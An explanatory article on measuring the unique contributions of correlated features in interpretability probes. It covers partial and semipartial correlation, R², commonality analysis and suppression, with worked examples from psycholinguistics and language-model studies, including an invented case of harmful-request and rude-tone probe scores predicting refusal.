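# Unique contributions of correlated features in interpretability probes

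## What probes measure and why correlated features are a problem

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a neural network's input, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement, from the numbers the network computes while processing that input. Researchers began using probes because these numbers have no obvious meaning on their own. The earliest studies in Belinkov's review of the field, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), date from 2015 and examined fixed word vectors. Later studies examined the inner layers of translation systems and language models.

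A probe can predict tense well even if the network represents only something correlated with tense, because properties of text rarely vary one at a time. For example, rare words are mostly words that people learn late, and rude messages may also be the ones that ask for something harmful. A probe's success on one property therefore doesn't show how much that property contributes once a researcher has accounted for the other.

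### Activations, linear probes and held-out data

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. It computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. BERT Large, an older text model, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per activation.

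A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a property that comes in degrees, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, write the prediction as

ŷ = w · (h − h̄) + b

where h is the activation, h̄ the average activation in the training data, w the list of weights and b a constant. For a property that comes in categories, such as part of speech, the probe has one list of weights per category and converts the totals into probabilities. To build a probe for word frequency, for example, a researcher collects the activations for a few thousand words, looks up how often each word occurs in a large body of text, and chooses the weights that bring ŷ closest to those counts. Many researchers prefer linear probes to more flexible ones because a flexible probe may work out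 the property for itself, in which case its success reveals little about the activation.

Even a linear probe has a thousand or more weights, so it can fit coincidental patterns in its training words. Researchers therefore test it on held-out data. For example, they might train the frequency probe on 3,200 words and evaluate its predictions only on another 800.

### Correlation, R² and residuals

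A study of children's reading gives simple examples of the statistics involved, without a neural network. In *The developmental English Lexicon Project (d-ELP)*, Compton, Rueckl and colleagues (2026) measured how hard American schoolchildren find it to read individual English words aloud. For 6,397 of these words, they compared this difficulty with six properties, including the word's frequency in print and its age of acquisition, meaning the age at which adults think they learned it.

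The correlation between two variables, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they follow a straight line. Age of acquisition correlated 0.68 with difficulty, since words people learn later are harder to read. Frequency correlated −0.48, since common words are easier.

R² is the share of an outcome's variance that a model explains. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. On held-out data, R² can be negative because a model can do worse than predicting the mean. For a straight line fitted to a single predictor, R² on the data used for fitting is the square of the correlation, which gives 0.46 for age of acquisition and 0.23 for frequency. All six word properties together gave an R² of 0.645.

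A residual is what remains of a variable after subtracting its best linear prediction from other variables. In the same data, frequency and age of acquisition correlated at −0.48. The average word had an age of acquisition of 7.75 years, and for a word one standard deviation more frequent than average, the best linear prediction is about 6.7 years. If adults report learning such a word at 8.0 years, its residual is about 1.3 years, meaning they learned it later than its frequency would suggest. Across all the words, these residuals are uncorrelated with frequency, which is why partial and semipartial correlation both use them to separate overlapping variables.

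A property's unique contribution can be much smaller than the variance it explains alone. Frequency alone explains 23% of the variance in reading difficulty, but when Compton and colleagues added it to a model that already had the other five properties, R² rose by only 0.019. Adding age of acquisition in the same way raised R² by 0.112. These increases exclude any variance that a property shares with the other five, which is included when the property is measured alone.

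### Label, direction and score

Papers on interpretability use the word "feature" loosely. Sometimes it means a label that a researcher assigns to an input, such as "past tense" or "happy", before examining the network. Sometimes it means a direction in activation space, which for a linear probe is the list of weights w. And sometimes it means the probe score, the number that results from projecting one activation onto that direction. Each input has its own probe score, whereas the probe's accuracy or R² describes performance over a whole test set.

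The distinction matters when comparing two probes. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in each of eight language models. They used system prompts to instruct the model to adopt, say, a happy or a sad manner, and took those instructions as the labels. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, with some rescaling. They then calculated probe scores over 100 conversations per model, and measured the similarity of two probes by both the angle between their directions and the correlation between their scores.

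Two probe directions can be at right angles while their scores rise and fall together, if the inputs in the dataset move the activations along both directions at once. For example, if every cheerful conversation in a dataset is also an interesting one, the wellbeing and interest scores will correlate whatever the angle between the two directions. A correlation between probe scores therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of data.

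### Three designs

What it means for a feature to "contribute" depends on which variable the researcher is trying to explain, and there are three common arrangements.

In the most familiar one, the outcome is the label and the activations are the predictors. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call this a decoding probe in *Beyond Decodability*, and they use grammatical category to show how it can mislead. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so a probe that picks up the identity of the word can predict the category from that alone. High accuracy is therefore compatible with a network that represents words but has no separate representation of nouns and verbs. The useful measure of contribution here is how much better the activation and the word together predict the category than the word alone does.

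The second arrangement, an encoding probe, predicts the activation from the labels. Shen and colleagues reverse the direction for a practical reason, which is that decoding accuracies for different labels aren't directly comparable. In wav2vec2, a speech model, their decoding probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These percentages measure success at different tasks, so they don't show that speaker identity shapes the activations more. An encoding probe uses both labels to predict the same activations. The contribution of speaker identity is how much less of the variance in the activations the probe explains when the researcher drops that label and keeps everything else, and the contribution of speech sounds is measured on the same scale.

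The third arrangement takes the network's behaviour as the outcome and several probe scores as the predictors. A score's contribution is the variation in behaviour it explains beyond what the other scores explain. Martorell and Bianchi collected the data for such a comparison when they asked each model to rate its own state from 0 to 9 and compared the ratings with all four probe scores. The rating was most strongly associated with the score from the probe for that state in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating was far more strongly associated with the interest score (0.77) than with the wellbeing score (0.10), which a study using only the wellbeing probe could not have found.

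### Overlapping word features in ten language models

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) illustrates the difficulty on a large scale. Tikhomirova and Wulff probed ten language models for 58 psycholinguistic features, which are properties of words that psychologists measure through ratings, reaction times or counts in text. They took the labels from psychNorms, a collection of 292 sets of such measurements assembled by Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024) in *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*. For every feature, model and layer, they trained a separate linear probe on 4,000 words at a time and recorded its held-out R². Frequency and similar lexical properties were most accessible in earlier layers, and properties such as emotional tone and concreteness in later ones. This order was broadly similar across the models.

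Several of the 58 features measure related things. People tend to meet the words they learned early more often, and to rate them as more familiar. *How adults' experience with words changes over time* (Juhasz, Devanny and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of English words. In six of them, age of acquisition and familiarity had an average correlation of −0.69. In a seventh, which chose its 72 words specifically to keep such variables apart, the correlation was only −0.18. The overlap therefore depends on how the words are selected, and it is large in an ordinary selection.

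As a control, Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the labels at random among the words, retrained the probes, and subtracted the resulting R² (between −0.58 and −0.01) from the R² on the true labels. The difference, known as selectivity, guards against probes that would do well on any labels, but not against correlated features. Shuffling the ages of acquisition breaks their link with both the words and word frequency, so the control probe can't use frequency to predict them, while the real probe still can. If the probe for age of acquisition works largely by picking up frequency, its performance will tend to rise and fall across the layers with the frequency probe's.

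The authors acknowledge that some of the features are correlated, including frequency, age of acquisition and familiarity, and they decline to read their layer patterns as "sharply separable psycholinguistic modules". They still argue that the order of the layers points to meaningful differences between categories of features. This seems fair for pairs with little overlap, such as frequency and concreteness, which correlated at only −0.10 in the reading data of Compton and colleagues. For frequency and age of acquisition, however, the study provides no way to tell whether the probes found two different profiles or measured the same one twice.

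### What a successful probe is evidence for

Researchers have drawn at least three conclusions from good probe performance. The weakest is that the feature can be decoded, meaning the activations contain enough information to predict it. Held-out performance, with a suitable baseline, supports this conclusion. A stronger conclusion is that the feature adds something that other features do not already supply, and supporting it requires measuring those competing features as well. The strongest is that the network uses the feature to produce its output. Testing this usually requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and checks the effect on the output. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed that the network uses what a probe finds.

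Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested all three on one feature. Human gamblers behave differently after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled, and the study asked whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, draws the same distinction. A direction derived from 756 pairs of prompts separated "paper" from "settled" situations in new prompts, so the feature was decodable. Without controls, a probe score one standard deviation higher predicted a wager 84.44 Swiss francs larger. When they controlled for other differences between the prompts, including the subject and the size of the amount, the difference shrank to 5.21 francs, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.776). They also added multiples of the direction to the model's activations while it was answering, and the median change in the wager was zero at every strength they tried.

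That last result has limits. About a quarter of the prompts yielded no usable comparison, and the steering covered only one direction at one layer, so the model might still use the distinction in some form the steering missed. But the gap between what a probe reads and what drives the output also appears outside gambling prompts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak overlap between the two for a truth probe in another Gemma model.

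A later one of the three conclusions can be true even when an earlier one is false. For example, if two features always occur together in the data, neither adds information beyond the other, but the network may still be using one of them.

### An example: harmful requests and rude tone

We can calculate these quantities by hand in an invented example with round numbers. Suppose a developer wants to know why a chat model refuses some messages. She has two linear probes, one for "harmful request" and one for "rude tone". For a large set of messages, she records both probe scores and the model's tendency to refuse, measured as the log-odds of a refusal. This is the third design, with behaviour as the outcome. The correlations are as follows.

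| Pair of variables | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Harmful-request score and refusal | 0.60 |
| Rude-tone score and refusal | 0.50 |
| Harmful-request score and rude-tone score | 0.70 |

On its own, the harmful-request score explains 36% of the variance in refusal, and the rude-tone score explains 25%. We could safely add these to get 61% only if the two scores were uncorrelated, but here they are strongly correlated.

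The overlap matters to the developer because the model may respond to rudeness as well as harm, and so refuse people who are merely rude. Or it may respond to harm alone, with rude tone predicting refusal only because rude messages in her set are so often harmful. If she rescales all three variables to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, she can use just the three correlations in the table to calculate how much variance each score explains, alone or alongside the other.

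## Partial and semipartial correlation

To find out whether rude tone helps predict refusal beyond what harmfulness predicts, the developer predicts each rude-tone score from the harmful-request score and subtracts the prediction. The residual is high for messages that are ruder than their harmfulness would suggest, and low for messages that are more polite. If this residual still correlates with refusal, the rude-tone score explains something about refusal that the harmful-request score doesn't.

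If she correlates the residual with refusal as measured, she gets the semipartial correlation, which some textbooks call the part correlation. If she also subtracts from refusal the value predicted from the harmful-request score, and correlates the two residuals, she gets the partial correlation. The harmful-request score is the control in both cases. With several controls, she computes each prediction from a regression on all of them together.

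### Formulas for two features

With one feature and one control, the partial and semipartial correlations depend only on three ordinary correlations. Let r₁ be the correlation between the outcome and the feature, r₂ the correlation between the outcome and the control, and r₁₂ the correlation between the feature and the control. All three variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The best linear prediction of the feature is then r₁₂ times the control. Subtracting it leaves a residual with a variance of 1 − r₁₂². The covariance of this residual with the outcome is r₁ − r₂r₁₂. Dividing by the residual's standard deviation turns the covariance into a correlation:

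semipartial = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / √(1 − r₁₂²)

For the partial correlation, we replace the outcome with its own residual, which has a variance of 1 − r₂². The covariance doesn't change, because we have only subtracted a multiple of the control from the outcome, and the feature's residual is uncorrelated with the control. The divisor does change:

partial = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (√(1 − r₁₂²) × √(1 − r₂²))

Since the extra term in the divisor is at most 1, the partial correlation is never smaller in absolute size than the semipartial.

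### The link to R²

The squared semipartial correlation is the feature's unique contribution, meaning the R² of the full model minus the R² of the model without the feature. To see why, note that the feature is just its residual plus a multiple of the control. A linear model with the control and the feature therefore makes the same predictions as one with the control and the residual. But the control and the residual are uncorrelated, so the variance they explain adds up:

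R² (full model) = R² (control alone) + semipartial²

The squared partial correlation compares the same gain with a smaller total. The controls have already explained part of the outcome, and only the rest is left for the feature to explain:

partial² = (R² with the feature − R² without it) / (1 − R² without it)

Both equations hold for any number of controls. Wuensch (2013), in *Multiple R2 and Partial Correlation/Regression Coefficients*, checked the first one on data from a student survey of 50 university classes. He predicted overall lecture quality from the instructor's teaching skills, the instructor's knowledge, exam quality, students' expected grade and enrollment. The five predictors explained 75.5% of the variance. Without teaching skills, the other four explained 57.2%, so teaching skills added 0.183 to R². He then correlated lecture quality with the residual of teaching skills,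 and the squared correlation was also 0.183.

In the children's reading data of Compton and colleagues, word frequency added 0.019 to R², for a total of 0.645. The other five word properties had left 0.374 of the variance unexplained, so the second equation gives a squared partial correlation of about 0.05 between frequency and reading difficulty. For age of acquisition, which added 0.112, it is about 0.24.

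### The refusal example in full

The harmful-request and rude-tone scores correlated 0.60 and 0.50 with refusal, and 0.70 with each other.

For the harmful-request score, the numerator is 0.60 − 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.25. Dividing by √(1 − 0.70²) = 0.714 gives a semipartial correlation of 0.350, whose square is 0.123. The rude-tone score alone explains 0.25 of the variance, so the R² of the full model is 0.25 + 0.123 = 0.373. The squared partial correlation is 0.123 divided by the 0.75 that rude tone leaves unexplained, which is 0.163, so the partial correlation is 0.404.

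For the rude-tone score, the numerator is 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.08, and the semipartial correlation is 0.08 / 0.714 = 0.112. Its square, 0.013, equals 0.373 − 0.36. Dividing this square by the remaining 0.64 gives a squared partial correlation of 0.020 and a partial correlation of 0.140.

| | Harmful request | Rude tone |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the score alone | 0.360 | 0.250 |
| R² of the full model without the score | 0.250 | 0.360 |
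| Semipartial correlation | 0.350 | 0.112 |
| Squared semipartial (unique contribution) | 0.123 | 0.013 |
| Partial correlation | 0.404 | 0.140 |
| Squared partial | 0.163 | 0.020 |

Rude tone explains 25% of the variance in refusal by itself, but it adds only 1.3 percentage points to what harm explains. Harm and tone together explain 37.3%, and their unique contributions add up to 13.5%. The rest is shared variance that either score could explain.

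### Standardised coefficients and the t-test

Regression software usually reports a third measure, the standardised coefficient β. It is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the feature rises by one standard deviation and the controls stay the same. For two features it is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

In the example, β is 0.490 for harm and 0.157 for rude tone. Unlike a correlation, β can exceed 1 when the features are strongly correlated with each other.

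Wuensch shows that β and the partial correlation are the same slope in different units. In the class data, one extra point for teaching skills went with 0.763 extra points for lecture quality, with the other predictors held constant. Rescaling this slope by the standard deviations of the two original ratings gives β (0.662), while using the standard deviations of the two residuals gives the partial correlation (0.654).

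All three measures have the same numerator, so if one of them is zero the others are too. A single t-test therefore covers all of them. With n observations, the degrees of freedom (df) are n minus the number of controls minus 2, and

t = partial × √(df / (1 − partial²)) = semipartial × √(df / (1 − R²))

where R² belongs to the full model. If the developer has 103 messages, t is 4.42 for harm and 1.41 for rude tone, and the second value is not statistically significant. With 500 messages and the same correlations, t for rude tone would be 3.15, which is significant at the usual thresholds, although tone would still add only 1.3 percentage points.

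Some software gets the test for the semipartial correlation wrong. Britto, in *Letter to the editor*, points out that ppcor, a package for the statistical language R, divides by 1 minus the squared semipartial where the formula requires 1 − R². He uses data on 45 American occupations in 1950, with income as the outcome and education and prestige as the predictors. The correct t for prestige is 5.00, and the package's formula gives 3.01. (The letter prints 5.06 and 3.63 because of two slips in the arithmetic.)

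Pingouin, a Python package whose developers tested it against ppcor, appears to have the same problem. In a documentation example with 30 observations and three controls, the semipartial correlation is 0.463, with a p-value of 0.015. The partial correlation of the same variables is 0.493, which implies a p-value of about 0.009. The two p-values should be identical, and the second is correct. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the p-value of the regression coefficient.

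### Why the two measures rank features alike

Within one model of one outcome, the partial and semipartial correlations always put the features in the same order of absolute size. We can rewrite the squared partial correlation as

partial² = 1 − (1 − R²) / (1 − R² without the feature)

The squared semipartial correlation of feature j is R² − R²₋ⱼ, where R² is from the full model and R²₋ⱼ is from the model without that feature. The squared partial correlation is 1 − (1 − R²)/(1 − R²₋ⱼ). Since R² is the same for every feature, both quantities vary only with R²₋ⱼ, and both are lower when it is higher. A feature with a larger semipartial correlation therefore also has a larger partial correlation, unless the full model explains the outcome perfectly, in which case every feature that adds anything has a partial correlation of 1 or −1.

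Switching measures therefore doesn't change which of the developer's two scores ranks higher, but it does change how far apart they look. Harm's unique contribution is 9.8 times that of rude tone, while its squared partial correlation is 8.3 times as large.

The t statistic also gives the same order, as Grömping (2015) notes in *Variable importance in regression models*. With three or more features, β may give a different order. It equals the semipartial correlation divided by the square root of the feature's tolerance, which is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. (The variance inflation factor is 1 divided by the tolerance.) In a model with only two features, both have the same tolerance, but in larger models tolerances can differ. In the class data, exam quality had a slightly larger absolute β than expected grade, 0.106 against 0.105. Yet expected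 grade made almost twice the unique contribution, 0.0069 against 0.0037, because exam quality overlapped more with the other predictors.

Grömping considers this scaling artificial when features are correlated. β describes a change of one full standard deviation in the feature, even if the feature hardly varies once the others are fixed. In *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, Hess describes a correction by the statistician Johan Bring, which uses the standard deviation that remains after controlling for the other features. Coefficients scaled this way rank features exactly as their t statistics do.

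### Comparing layers, models and outcomes

The proof no longer applies when a researcher compares results from different models or outcomes, because the controls then explain different amounts of variance. Suppose the developer repeats her analysis with probes from two layers and adds the same feature to a set of controls each time. The feature raises R² by 0.04 in both layers. In the early layer, the controls explain 20% of the variance in refusal, so the squared partial correlation is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05. In the late layer, they explain 90%, so the squared partial correlation is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40.

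The two measures can even rank the layers in opposite orders. If the gain in the early layer were 0.08, the feature would add twice as much there as in the late layer, but its squared partial correlation would be only 0.10 in the early layer, compared with 0.40 in the late layer.

If she wants to know how much less of the variation in refusal she could predict without the feature, she needs the squared semipartial correlation. It is a share of the same total variation for every layer, so she can compare layers. Dick, Comer and colleagues (*Meaningful Associations Redux*, 2025) recommend the semipartial correlation for similar reasons in large studies of adolescent brain development, where tiny effects are often statistically significant.

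The partial correlation is better suited to comparing messages that are alike in every other measured respect. The manual for Stata's *pcorr* command says it attempts to estimate the correlation we would see if the other variables did not vary. If the developer wants to know whether ruder messages get more refusals among equally harmful messages, 0.140 is a more direct answer than 0.112. The partial correlation also shows how much of the variation left by the controls a feature accounts for, which is useful when the controls leave so little variation that no feature could add much to R².

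This interpretation assumes that the linear model is reasonable. In Stata's example, which predicts car prices from weight and other properties, the manual notes that buyers may not place equal value on every extra 1,000 pounds. Similarly, if a chat model refuses only above some threshold of harmfulness, a straight line will leave some of harm's influence in the residual of refusal. Rude tone may then appear to explain that residual if the relationship between tone and harm is also curved.

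The choice also affects results that form a curve over layers or time. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) predicted EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp) from a vision network, a language model and the two combined. To isolate the vision network's contribution, it calculated the partial correlation between the recordings and the combined prediction, controlling for the language model's prediction, separately for every electrode and time point. A peak in this partial correlation could mean that the vision network adds more at that moment, or that the language model leaves less variance unexplained. The ambiguity is small if the language model explains only a few percent of the variance throughout, because the partial and semipartial correlations are then nearly equal.

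Readers can't always tell from the software which measure a paper used. The paper *partR2*, which introduces an R package of the same name, lists several packages that calculate the partial R² and at least one that calculates the part R², the squared semipartial correlation.

### Rank-based versions and residualising only the outcome

The Pearson correlations used so far are sensitive to extreme values and assume a straight-line relationship. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead. If five messages have log-odds of refusal of −4, −3, −1, 0 and 9, their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the extreme fifth message no longer dominates. For a partial Spearman correlation, the researcher ranks the outcome, the feature and any numerical controls, then applies the residual recipe to the ranks. The square of this correlation is a share of the variance in the ranks, so it doesn't equal a gain in the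 ordinary R².

A less common version of the semipartial correlation removes the controls from the outcome but not from the feature. Pingouin offers both versions. Herve's R function *pcor* removes the controls only from the variable labelled y, so the result depends on which variable the user puts there. A researcher may calculate the less common version unintentionally by regressing the controls out of an outcome and then correlating the residuals with an unadjusted probe score.

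For two features the formula is

outcome-only semipartial = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / √(1 − r₂²)

In the refusal example, this gives 0.289 for harm and 0.100 for rude tone. The squares, 0.083 and 0.010, are smaller than the unique contributions of 0.123 and 0.013, and they don't correspond to any change in R². The square equals the squared partial correlation multiplied by the feature's tolerance. It shrinks as the feature overlaps more with the controls, because the part of the feature that the controls predict is uncorrelated with the outcome's residual. For the same reason, with three or more features, this version can rank them differently from the other two measures.

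### Word concreteness in five language models

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, studied concreteness, which is high for "table" and low for "justice". They chose 40 German nouns and took a vector for each from five models: fastText and word2vec, which assign one fixed vector to each word, and the input layers of two BERT models and GPT-2. They also asked 40 people to rate how concrete the nouns were.

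For every pair of nouns, they calculated the distance between the two vectors and the difference between the two concreteness ratings. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these two numbers over the 780 pairs, without training a probe. A positive correlation means that nouns far apart in concreteness also tend to be far apart in the model. For the partial correlation, they controlled for differences in word frequency, word length and similarity in spelling to other words.

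| Model | Raw correlation | Partial correlation | Squared partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| word2vec | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.084 |
| BERT base | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.029 |
| BERT large | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

The paper reports the partial correlations as "unique variance explained by concreteness" for every model except GPT-2. This is inaccurate, since a correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance. A reader who takes fastText's 0.30 to mean 30% would overstate the result more than threefold, because the squared value is 0.09. Even the squared value is a share only of the variance in ranked distances that the controls leave unexplained.

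The difference between partial and semipartial correlation barely matters here. In BERT large, where the controls explained the most variance, their separate correlations with the model's distances were 0.19, 0.02 and 0.14. If the controls were uncorrelated with one another, they would together explain about 6% of the variance, and the unique contribution of concreteness would be 0.046 instead of 0.048. The comparison between models is therefore the same on either measure. Pingouin, which the researchers used, treats the 780 pairs as independent observations, although each noun appears in 39 of them, so its p-values are probably too small.

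The choice of controls is a more serious limit on the claim that the contribution is unique. The nouns were already largely matched for frequency, length and spelling, which helps explain why controlling for these changed so little. The controls did not include imageability (how easily a word brings a picture to mind), a stronger competitor that had a correlation of 0.93 with concreteness in these 40 nouns.

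Iaia and colleagues did include imageability in a second analysis, which is closer to a semipartial correlation because it adjusts only one side. They subtracted from the models' vectors whatever a linear model could predict from one word property, and left a set of human similarity judgements unchanged. Removing concreteness reduced the correlation between the models' distances and the human judgements by 20.6% on average. Removing imageability reduced it less, but the change was statistically significant in every model except word2vec. They removed each property separately, so this doesn't establish what concreteness contributes beyond imageability.

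### Predicting which steering vectors work

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses partial correlation for a different purpose. Steering, or adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations, works much better for some behaviours than for others, and the paper examines whether a simple property of the activations can predict when it will succeed.

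They used six chat models and 38 datasets about personality traits, truthfulness and safety. Each prompt came with one answer that displayed the behaviour and one that didn't. The steering direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. Steerability was the slope of a straight line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the answer that displayed the behaviour. Their predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering direction divided by the total variance of the activations within the two groups.

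Each observation was one combination of dataset and layer. Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with steerability. The partial correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer. The results for each model are below, with Pearson correlations first and Spearman correlations second.

| Model | Raw | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
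|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.78 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai calculated partial correlations, as an appendix makes clear that they residualised both variables. The main text describes correlating the signal-to-noise ratio "with the residuals", which could also mean a semipartial correlation that adjusts only the outcome.

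The controls here are categories, so regressing a variable on them subtracts each category's average. The partial correlation controlling for dataset measures whether layers with a higher signal-to-noise ratio are also more steerable within the same dataset, while the one controlling for layer compares datasets within the same layer. The study controlled for dataset and layer one at a time, so its results don't show how much of the association would remain after controlling for both.

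Partial correlation is a suitable measure for the paper's claim that the association persists after these adjustments, and the Pearson results support the claim. The Spearman results are weaker. Controlling for dataset lowers them in five of the six models, from 0.68 to 0.43 in the larger Qwen model. A few layers with extreme values may be keeping the Pearson correlations high.

Alone, the signal-to-noise ratio explains 0.76², or 58%, of the variance in steerability. The squared partial correlation, 0.74², means that it explains 55% of the variance the dataset leaves unexplained. Its unique contribution to the total variance depends on how much the dataset explains. If the dataset explained 10% of the variance, that contribution would be 49%, and if the dataset explained half, it would be 27%. The small drop from 0.76 to 0.74 therefore doesn't show that the signal-to-noise ratio adds almost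 as much to a model that includes the dataset as it explains alone.

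## Variance that several features share

In the refusal example, the unique contributions of the harmful-request and rude-tone scores add up to 0.135 of an R² of 0.373, which leaves 0.237 of shared variance (figures are rounded). The developer can report the shared variance separately or divide it between the two scores by some rule.

### Commonality analysis

Commonality analysis reports the shared variance separately. It splits R² into a unique part for each feature and a common part for each combination of features. For two features, the developer fits one model with harm, one with tone and one with both, and calculates

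shared = R² (harm) + R² (tone) − R² (both) = 0.360 + 0.250 − 0.373 = 0.237

The first two terms each include the overlap and the third includes it only once, so subtracting the third from the sum of the first two leaves the overlap. The variance explained by three features has seven parts (one unique to each feature, one shared by each pair, and one shared by all three), and with ten features there are 1,023 parts. Researchers with many features therefore often sort them into a few blocks and treat each block as one feature.

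Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used two blocks to study why language models predict human brain activity. Their outcome was the activity of seven people's brains, recorded by fMRI while they listened to stories. The first block, L, contained activations from a middle layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B. The second, S, contained scores from a system called SCRIBE, which rates each word in context on 65 semantic properties such as taste, faces and duration. For every small volume of brain tissue, they fitted linear models with L, with S and with both. They trained the models on nine stories, correlated the predictions with the recorded activity for a tenth, and squared the correlations:

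unique to the language model = r² (L and S) − r² (S)

unique to SCRIBE = r² (L and S) − r² (L)

shared = r² (L) + r² (S) − r² (L and S)

Across the whole brain, r² was 0.039 for the language model, 0.028 for SCRIBE and 0.039 for both together. The shared part was 0.028, which is 71% of what the language model explained and 98% of what SCRIBE explained. The language model's unique part was 0.011 and SCRIBE's was only 0.0007, although SCRIBE's was positive in all seven participants.

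The language model's activations therefore predicted nearly everything that SCRIBE predicted about brain activity. This shared variance may come from the 65 semantic properties or from something else that both blocks track, such as the number of content words spoken during each scan. Kolling and Toneva found that this number raises the correlations between SCRIBE properties, but they did not include it as a third block. The variance that only the language model explained is also hard to interpret, because its activations reflected at least 256 preceding words, while SCRIBE used a window of ten.

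The study also shows how shared variance can hide the role of individual features. Removing a single SCRIBE property and retraining the models reduced the part shared with the language model by about 3% at most. The separate reductions for the 20 properties with the largest effects added up to 17%, but removing all 20 together reduced the shared part by 27%. When only one property is missing, correlated properties make up for much of the loss.

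### Suppression

The shared part can be negative. Suppose the developer studies a second chat model, in which the harmful-request score correlates at 0.5 with refusal. She adds a score from a probe for message length. Length has a correlation of 0 with refusal but 0.6 with the harmful-request score, perhaps because the harmful messages used to train the harmful-request probe happened to be long.

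The R² of the full model is 0.5² / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.39. Harm alone explains 0.25 of the variance and length alone explains none. The unique contribution of harm is therefore 0.39 − 0 = 0.39, and that of length is 0.39 − 0.25 = 0.14. The shared part is 0.25 + 0 − 0.39 = −0.14.

Length helps because it removes noise from the harmful-request score. It predicts 36% of the variance in that score, and none of this 36% is related to refusal. Subtracting the part that length predicts leaves a residual with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the same covariance with refusal as the original score. The correlation with refusal therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, whose square is 0.39.

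Friedman and Wall (*Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, 2005) trace the term "suppressor variable" to Horst, who used it in 1941 for a variable like length in this example. Other authors call the same phenomenon enhancement. Suppressing irrelevant variance in one variable enhances its power to explain the outcome (*Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation*, 2021).

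The usual diagram of regression represents each variable as a circle and shared variance as the area where circles overlap, so it cannot show a negative shared part. The diagram works for two variables, but with three, according to *A consistent and general modified Venn diagram approach* (2018), drawing each pairwise overlap to match its squared correlation often gives the wrong value for the variance that two of the variables jointly explain in the third.

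*Supplemental notes on Semipartial Correlations*, a set of teaching notes, describes how a graduate student discovered the problem in a lecturer's example. Education and job experience together explained 84.5% of the variance in income, but their squared semipartial correlations, 0.773 and 0.130, add up to more than 0.90. The area where all three circles overlap would have to be about −0.06. Unlike message length, both predictors correlated positively with the outcome. But they correlated negatively with each other, so each partly masked the other's relationship with income until the model included both.

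The notes suggest that the circles are adequate when all the correlations are positive, but this isn't always true. If both features correlate positively with the outcome and with each other, the shared part is negative whenever

r₁₂ > 2r₁r₂ / (r₁² + r₂²)

In the original refusal example, the right-hand side is 0.98, well above the correlation of 0.7 between harm and tone. But if two features had correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 with the outcome, the right-hand side would be only 0.38, and a correlation of 0.6 between the features would make the shared part about −0.05.

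With more than two features, overlap and suppression can occur in the same model. *Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* (2012) gives an example with a total R² of 0.301 and three predictors whose correlations with the outcome are 0.50, 0 and 0.25. The first and third predictors overlap, with a shared part of 0.041. The second predictor has a unique contribution of 0.034 despite its zero correlation with the outcome, and its shared parts with the first and third are −0.030 and −0.010.

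### What a suppressor could be in a network

Message length has a unique contribution of 0.14 in the second refusal example, but the network may not use length at all when it computes whether to refuse. The noise could be entirely in the developer's harmful-request probe. Or the network's own representation of harm could contain the same noise and a later layer could subtract it, in which case length would be part of the computation. The correlations would be identical in both cases.

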